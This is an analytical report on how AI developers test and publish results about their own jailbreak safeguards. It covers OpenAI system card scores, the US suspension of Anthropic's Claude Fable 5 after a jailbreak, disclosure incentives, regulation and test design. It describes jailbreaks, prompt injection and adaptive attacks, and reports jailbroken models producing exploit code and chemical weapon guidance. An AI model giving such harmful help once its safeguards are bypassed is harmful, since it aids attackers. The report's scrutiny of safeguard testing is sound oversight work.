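# Conflicts of interest when AI developers test and report on their own safeguards

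## What developers report about their safeguards

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release and publish the results themselves. Much of this testing concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The company that sells the model usually builds the safeguards, designs the test, grades the answers and writes the report, and it gains when the report looks good. Outsiders also run some tests, but they often depend on the developer for access, and the developer often publishes their findings in its own report.

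### Terms

Safeguards come in several forms. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and can lead to a ban.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a domain, though testers set the exact threshold differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term for jailbreaks that work on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI says it concentrates on them in cybersecurity because serious misuse there takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange spends far more effort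 and gets worse results.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Human experts or other AI models can do it. Testers usually measure the results by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the safeguards fail. The choice between attempts and requests can change the result greatly. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and gets through exactly once on 50 of them, the attack success rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of requests. Neither figure is the chance that a real attacker will succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives this caution about some of OpenAI's percentages.

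A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. Most of these tests are first-party evaluations, which the developer designs, runs and reports itself. In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation runs the test, even if the developer pays for it or grants special access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to an unreleased OpenAI model on October 26, 2026. It delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, then published its own account in December. OpenAI supplied the versions of the model that SecureBio tested.

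### The jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, with a flagship model named Sol and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Newer system cards have followed, most recently OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. The July card for GPT-5.6 is still useful to examine because it describes OpenAI's own tests and the involvement of hired testers and a government institute.

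Robustness results appear in two chapters. A short one near the front covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's higher-priority instructions, often through text hidden in material the model reads. A much longer one near the end covers safeguards, as part of OpenAI's assessment of severe biological and cyber risks.

Readers need to know what protects Sol in normal use to understand the jailbreak result in the front chapter. The first safeguard is Sol's refusal training. A classifier also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer and a separate check determines whether to block it. Another classifier identifies conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a second model, which checks the content against OpenAI's policy and can also block it.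 Accounts that trigger too many alarms may go to a deeper automated or human review.

OpenAI runs the jailbreak test on the model without its full set of production safeguards, so the test measures only the protection from refusal training. The card discloses this. Leaving out the other safeguards probably makes the model look weaker than the product, so this choice runs against OpenAI's commercial interest. It also means that customers cannot tell from the score how often the product would fail.

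The attacks come from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises. They run over several turns of conversation and adjust to the model's answers. OpenAI reasonably leaves them out of the card, because publishing strong jailbreaks would help attackers. But this means outsiders can't judge how hard the attacks are, or how closely they resemble attacks that the company had already trained the model to resist.

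A grader then scores each answer by whether it would meaningfully facilitate harm, and OpenAI combines the scores into a "worst-case defender success rate", where higher is better. The July card does not state the exact rule explicitly, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, does so for the same kind of test. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

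The expected score falls quickly as the attacker is allowed more attempts. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of working, the expected score at a budget of *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, the model scores 98% against one attempt, about 82% against ten and about 13% against a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps trying near-copies of the same attack does worse. In either case, a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. Grading errors also matter more at large budgets, since one wrongly graded answer can turn a success into a failure, and OpenAI expects results to vary more at those budgets.

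OpenAI reports the values in a chart. In the accompanying text, it gives no figures and states only that Sol performs comparably to recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. It describes the results as "directional rather than definitive" and adds that it is still changing the evaluation. OpenAI used almost the same wording, again with a chart, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for new versions of the models.

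Comparison with older cards is hard too. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used the same name for the score but graded answers on whether they complied with its safety policies, rather than on whether they facilitated harm. OpenAI had also replaced the whole benchmark shortly before that, ahead of the GPT-5.4 launch. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5.6* that such changes make many measurements incompatible with past cards. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, so a reader often sees a score and wonders, "well, is that good?"

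### The other evidence in the card

The safeguards chapter gives more numbers. It first sets out which attackers and attacks OpenAI is guarding against, then covers the model's refusals, again without the other layers of safeguards. On the most severe biological requests, Sol gave a safe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. On cybersecurity requests taken from real use, the score rose from 92.8% to 98.1%. Readers can compare several models in these tables but cannot inspect the prompts or regrade the answers.

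OpenAI also reports recall for the monitoring system that scans conversations, meaning the share of high-risk cases that the system flags. Overall recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult by using borderline real conversations, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. The monitor therefore missed nearly one in five of the cybersecurity cases, which is an unflattering result for OpenAI to publish. The result is also hard for outsiders to interpret, because it depends on which cases went into the test set and the table doesn't include a matching false alarm rate.

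If the model answers unsafely in 5.7% of severe biological cases and the monitor misses 5.2%, about 0.3% would get through both layers, provided that the failures are independent and the two test sets are alike. OpenAI says that it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but the separate scores don't show how well this works. If the same requests tend to defeat both layers, the true figure could be closer to 5%.

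OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first campaign and on 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

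This is the most informative first-party result in the card, because it concerns the whole system and a demanding outcome. But the 0% applies to only one attack, after OpenAI had studied it and strengthened the system in response. Outsiders can follow the logic of the experiment and judge whether the measure is sensible, but they cannot rerun the attack or find out how the runners-up performed. The amount of computing used is only loosely related to how thorough the search was. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and it says the automated search will continue after release.

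OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which had access for more than a month from June 3, 2026, and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI let them see details that real attackers would not have, such as live feedback from the classifiers. In the passage on their work, OpenAI does not name the organisations or say how many jailbreaks they found or how serious these were. It says it mitigated all findings before launch. This is third-party evaluation by the definition above, but the public has only OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI presents its long relationships with the testers as a strength because they do not have to start from scratch with each model. That is plausible, but testing firms would also like to keep such relationships.

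The last outside source is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing. The institute neither sells the model nor depends on its sales. Because the card names the institute, readers can compare OpenAI's account with the institute's own publications, which they cannot do for the four unnamed firms.

Developers keep some details secret mainly for safety, rather than to protect their image. OpenAI withheld the details of four scenarios for novel biological threats, saying that publishing them could be dangerous, but shared the material with selected outside parties. Any scheme for checking safeguard claims has to allow for the fact that evidence strong enough to convince a sceptical reader would often help an attacker too.

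### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest exists when whoever designs, grades or publishes a test has a stake in the result. A developer that tests its own safeguards has a conflict because of its position, even if every figure it publishes is accurate, much as a judge would in a relative's case.

A developer's stake in the result can bias a safeguard test unintentionally, because testing involves many small decisions with no single right answer. Testers have to decide which attacks to include and how to score an answer that is harmful in tone but too vague to be useful. They naturally look for a bug in the test when a score is surprisingly bad, but are less inclined to look when it is surprisingly good. They also have to decide when to stop searching for jailbreaks, and it is tempting to stop right after a successful fix, since more searching could only worsen the result.

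Each decision may be defensible alone, but together they can change a reported result substantially. If five such choices each remove a tenth of the failures that would otherwise count, the reported failure rate falls by about 41% without anyone lying. The GPT-5.6 card contains no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out because they cannot see most of the decisions.

Testers with a stake in the result make mistakes that mostly make the safeguard look better than it is. This bias differs from lack of skill, which leads to mistakes in both directions, and from fraud, in which someone reports what they know to be false. Training helps an unskilled tester and penalties deter a dishonest one, but neither does much for a competent and honest team that gives itself the benefit of the doubt.

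A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The GPT-5.6 card includes several results that a company trying only to look good would have left out, including the regression in biology, the 80.6% recall and the institute's jailbreaks. These count in OpenAI's favour, but readers can't tell from them what else the company measured. A developer known for candour also has the same stake in its next result as any other developer.

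### Who relies on the reports

Business customers are one audience for these reports. They have to decide whether to build a product on a model, and few could run a serious safeguard test of their own. Some get the results second-hand. For example, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note with advice for enterprise buyers, draws on OpenAI's system card for that model.

Governments without their own testers also have to start from what developers tell them about their safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, only users whom the White House had specifically approved could use GPT-5.6 while it was in preview. Officials who make such decisions need to know how well the safeguards hold. Insurers that cover losses from AI misuse are in a similar position, but they also need the probability of a loss, which an attack success rate on a developer's own set of attacks doesn't give them.

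The reader with the most immediate power over a launch is inside the company, typically a release committee that has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes the evaluations in its system cards as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". A test biased towards favourable results therefore misleads the developer first, while it is still easy to hold the model back.

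## What developers gain or lose from a robustness claim

A favourable safeguard result helps a developer sell its model and release it on time. Since June 2026, developers have also known that an unfavourable result can lead a government to force a model off the market. But they also have reason not to overstate robustness, because an exaggerated claim may soon be publicly disproved.

### Sales, launch dates and rivals

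Business customers can measure a model's speed, price and accuracy in a trial, but most have to trust the developer's claims about its resistance to jailbreaks. The developer therefore has a reason to make the strongest claim the evidence supports.

Customers notice when safeguards make a model less useful much more easily than they notice the misuse that safeguards prevent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the older model's help and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Its overall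 score on the firm's tests hardly changed. A biology company sees the loss in its own field at once, so a developer gains from loosening its safeguards for as long as it can still describe them as strong.

An approaching launch date adds to the pressure on a developer to discount a failed test. A developer whose safeguards fail shortly before release can delay, restrict the product or decide that the test was too harsh. Delay costs revenue and may let a rival launch first. Reinterpreting the test avoids both problems, at least in the short term. Anthropic says it restricted Fable 5, writing in its launch post that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". That protected the launch date without requiring a generous reading of the tests, although the post is the company's own account of its motives.

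Competition also affects what developers gain from a robustness claim, because they have no shared test for deciding whose safeguards are better. In the same post, Anthropic reported that an unnamed outside partner had found Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it tested. The only other models Anthropic named in that comparison were its own. A chart from an internal test also compared Fable 5 with earlier Anthropic models, including one with no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the safeguards "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". That may be true, but a competitor would need comparable access and attacks to refute it, and would find it easier to publish an equally strong claim about itself.

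### Safety frameworks as release gates

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a written policy on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. OpenAI first tests whether a model has reached a "High" level of capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. If it has, the company must, before deploying the model, add safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides and can accept whatever risk remains.

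A developer can justify releasing a model by finding either that it is not dangerous enough to need special safeguards or that its safeguards are good enough. As models improve, the first finding becomes harder to defend, and the decision comes to depend on the second. Because the developer also decides what counts as "good enough", it is then approving its own release.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyberdefenders and companies that maintain critical software. It said it hoped to release such capabilities to everyone once safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9, it announced that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". The announcement summarises many tests in support of this claim but doesn't state a score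 the safeguards had to reach.

Repeated attempts make a gate of this kind easier to pass by luck. Suppose an inadequate safeguard has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If the team gets three attempts and needs only one pass, the chance of a wrong release rises to about 27%, assuming the results are independent. Teams usually improve the safeguard between tests, so a late pass often reflects real progress, but readers cannot tell progress from luck unless the developer also reports the failures.

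Developers can also change their own safety requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one developer's lax safeguards can lower the standard for another. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

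Safety frameworks are better than nothing. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the general public for two months, at an obvious commercial cost, and staff can cite a written rule when they argue for delay. But the rule does little to reduce the conflict of interest, because the company applies it to itself.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with the full set of safeguards. Mythos 5, which lacked some of them, went to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for use in cyberdefence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

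Anthropic acknowledged some weakness in the launch post. It wrote that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one". SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours the institute had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step malicious actions, although it had not completed a full long task. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models.

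Researchers at Amazon then found another way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Other accounts differ about how the warning arose. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

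Amazon also had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a suspension, but it develops competing models. Neither fact shows whether its finding was sound.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order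 as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and had never before told it of a national security threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's fullest public account on X, saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

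Even Amodei's whereabouts are in dispute. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Apart from Sacks, the people giving these accounts are mostly unnamed and belong to one side or the other.

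The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti's source said that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nobody has published evidence of this, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos and before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which Sacks said did not affect the decision. If officials had several motives, the order is weaker evidence to other developers that a narrow jailbreak alone will get a model suspended.

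### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour rather than a broad range of harmful help. In its June 12 statement, the company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

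Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while it was trying to get its flagship model back on the market. Some outsiders supported its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with its contents. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer and given her the report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which she and dozens of other specialists argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. Their support is stronger evidence because others can check their claim, although many of them use such models at work and wanted Fable 5 back.

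The case for the government starts with Anthropic's own decision, noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, that the version without safeguards posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If someone could easily get past the safeguards, the public version might carry much of the same risk.

The disagreement is about what the jailbreak would have enabled on harder targets. If weaker models can find the same flaws, Amazon's demonstration provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities. But the same technique might have worked on a target that only a Mythos-class model could handle. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to such models, a claim that readers cannot check if they have only the company's summary.

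The government has given even less technical evidence in public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's centre for testing AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

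### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the order, but talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on June 26, when he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the restrictions later. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could control who used it.

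Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a letter quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

All the available information about the repair comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and it says the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Like OpenAI's 0% result for GPT-5.6, the 99% figure covers only one known attack, after the developer had built a defence against it.

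Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did reach that verdict on the old safeguards, the suspension is harder to justify on technical grounds. But Anthropic is the only source for the verdict, and it gives no method, number of attempts or score. The lack of a public CAISI report is little evidence either way, because administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety noted. Lutnick's decision to lift the controls is evidence only that the government was satisfied enough to let the models return.

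### How the case raises the price of admitting a jailbreak

Before June 2026, a developer that admitted to a serious jailbreak could expect bad press, questions from customers and some urgent engineering. Then Anthropic lost its best public model for almost three weeks. The timing was especially bad because it had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. Its customers suffered too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models and to prepare to block or reroute those calls. Buyers who do this may also move some of their work to other suppliers permanently.

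A simple model shows how this affects disclosure. Let *q* be the chance that admitting a jailbreak leads to a suspension, and let *L* be the cost of that suspension. A developer that stays silent runs a chance *r* that someone else exposes the flaw. Assume that a suspension then follows, with an extra cost *E* for having hidden the problem. Silence is cheaper when

*r*(*L* + *E*) < *qL*.

If *q* is 20% and *r* is 10%, a developer does better by staying silent unless *E*, the extra cost of concealment, is larger than *L*, the cost of the suspension. The Fable 5 order showed every developer of similar models that *L* can be very large. Penalties for concealment increase *E*, and more outside testing increases *r*.

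The government's account suggests a different lesson. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, a developer can reduce *q* by admitting a flaw and repairing it quickly, and Anthropic received the order because it dismissed the report. Developers have to guess which account better predicts what officials will do next time, and without a published standard, a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to say less.

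Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. An executive order from early June had set up only a voluntary system for sharing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat may persuade developers to submit their models for testing, but it gives them little reason to volunteer bad results.

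The case also gives developers a stronger reason to call a jailbreak narrow. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers already have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and he reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale.

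A developer may also become more modest about what its model can do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. A company that advertises a dangerous capability therefore has more to lose by admitting any later jailbreak of that model.

Government pressure did produce some openness. After the suspension, Anthropic created a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the company did this because it needed to show that it had a credible process. They note that its programme for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks remains much more closed.

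It is uncertain whether the government could do the same again. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress did not design export controls for publicly available AI services. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls the order a significant new use of those powers. If a court ruled against this use, developers would risk less by admitting a jailbreak.

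### Publication duties and false statements

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large AI developers to publish safety information. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to publish safety information. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

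| | What developers publish | Penalties for false statements | Whistleblowers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | In force since January 1, 2026 |
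| New York RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No section of its own; general state labour law protects reports of illegal acts and of substantial public danger | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information | Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to authorities; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; power to fine since August 2, 2026 |

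None of these rules prescribes a jailbreak test, a number of attempts or a minimum score. A developer can comply by summarising the tests it chose, and it can remove sensitive details. Under SB 53, it must explain these redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

SB 53 is also limited in scope. Part of its ban on false statements covers claims about catastrophic risk, which must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Misleading claims about safeguards against human hackers, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute, could therefore fall outside that part of the ban. Discovering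 a jailbreak doesn't by itself count as an incident that a developer must report to the state.

The Californian ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is fair to developers, but it means the law mainly covers dishonesty and carelessness, and will rarely apply to a sincere team that resolved each doubtful choice in its own favour. SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, which is useful but gives them a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break.

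The penalties differ greatly in size. A million dollars is about 0.0001 per cent of Anthropic's June valuation. An EU fine could reach €900 million for a company with €30 billion in turnover. That fine would apply to breaches of the Act and to misleading information given to regulators, and a boastful launch post might involve neither.

Whistleblowers could expose choices that published summaries don't reveal. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose work concerns critical safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The law doesn't extend this protection to testers at outside firms, even though they may know more than most employees about how the safeguards failed.

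These state laws may not last in their present form. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June, would override local laws on AI development and require independent audits, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Consumer-protection and securities law

General laws against misleading claims apply more broadly than the AI laws because they aren't limited to catastrophic risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive commercial practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

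In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado over its claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text. An unsupported claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks would raise similar issues. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It usually obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

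Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with the sale of securities, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue under the rule must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter standard, because it can be liable for a material error in its registration statement even if the error was innocent. A developer preparing to list its shares therefore has good reason to check its safety claims carefully.

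In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that half-truths can violate Rule 10b-5(b), a securities fraud rule, but pure omissions cannot. A developer that never mentions jailbreaks may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that reports its successes and leaves out a known failure. Vague praise is also safer, because courts often dismiss phrases such as "industry-leading" as ordinary sales talk. So the threat of lawsuits should make precise claims more accurate, but it may also lead developers to publish fewer of them.

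### Liability and records of known flaws

A developer may also hesitate to write down what it knows. If someone uses a jailbroken model in an attack and the victims sue for negligence, they would try to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. An internal report describing the same jailbreak, dated months before the attack, would be very helpful to them, and a court could order the company to hand it over. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

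Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude from this that a developer has a perverse incentive to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That is consistent with such an incentive, but understaffing would also explain it, as they partly acknowledge. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it kept fewer records as a result.

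The argument also has legal limits. An outside report of a flaw puts the developer on notice even if no one answers it, and the sender keeps a copy. A developer that avoids testing may look negligent for that reason alone. US federal courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that defendants are not discouraged from making repairs. The incentive to avoid records is probably strongest for flaws that only the developer's own staff have found, particularly if the developer decided to release the model anyway.

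### Incentives to be accurate

Developers also have selfish reasons to find their own weaknesses and describe them correctly. The most immediate is that outsiders start attacking a popular model as soon as it is released. Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic had partly protected itself by writing in the launch post that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. A company that had promised an unbreakable system would have been in a much worse position that week.

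Losing trust hurts a developer, especially one that markets itself on safety. Sacks's criticism stung because he could contrast Anthropic's conduct with its statements that safety comes first. The company also appears to have spent heavily to avoid a failure. It says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, and it admits that this has hurt it with those customers.

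Misuse can also hurt the developer directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and a developer's systems and customers are attractive targets for such groups. Anthropic also uses classifiers to try to stop competitors from training copies of Fable 5 on its answers. A developer that wrongly convinced itself that those safeguards worked could lose its technical lead.

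These incentives are weaker than they would be if the developer paid for all the harm. Most victims of a cyberattack or a biological attack would have no connection to the company, and investigators might never establish which model helped the attacker. A launch also brings in revenue immediately, while a disaster may come years later or not at all.

What developers gain or lose also depends on whether outsiders can discover an error. If a developer claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, anyone with access to the product can look for one, and a successful attacker may well publish the result. But a recall figure from a private set of conversations can stay wrong for years without anyone outside the company noticing. Developers have the most freedom to flatter themselves in results that outsiders can't check, and system cards contain many of these.

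## How test design changes a robustness score

A developer makes at least eight choices before it has a robustness score to report. It chooses the attacks, the number of attempts, the skill of the attacker and the harmful requests. It also decides whether to test the bare model or the full product, who or what grades the answers, what counts as a successful attack, and which earlier model to use for comparison. Any of these choices can change the score a lot, and a tester who hopes for a good result can usually find a respectable reason to pick the option that makes the safeguards look stronger.

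### Which attacks

The easiest way to get a high score is to test a safeguard against old attacks. A new safeguard often blocks well-known jailbreaks because its designers had them in mind. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the safeguard, is a much harder test.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive attack more than 95%. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the leading developers know about the problem.

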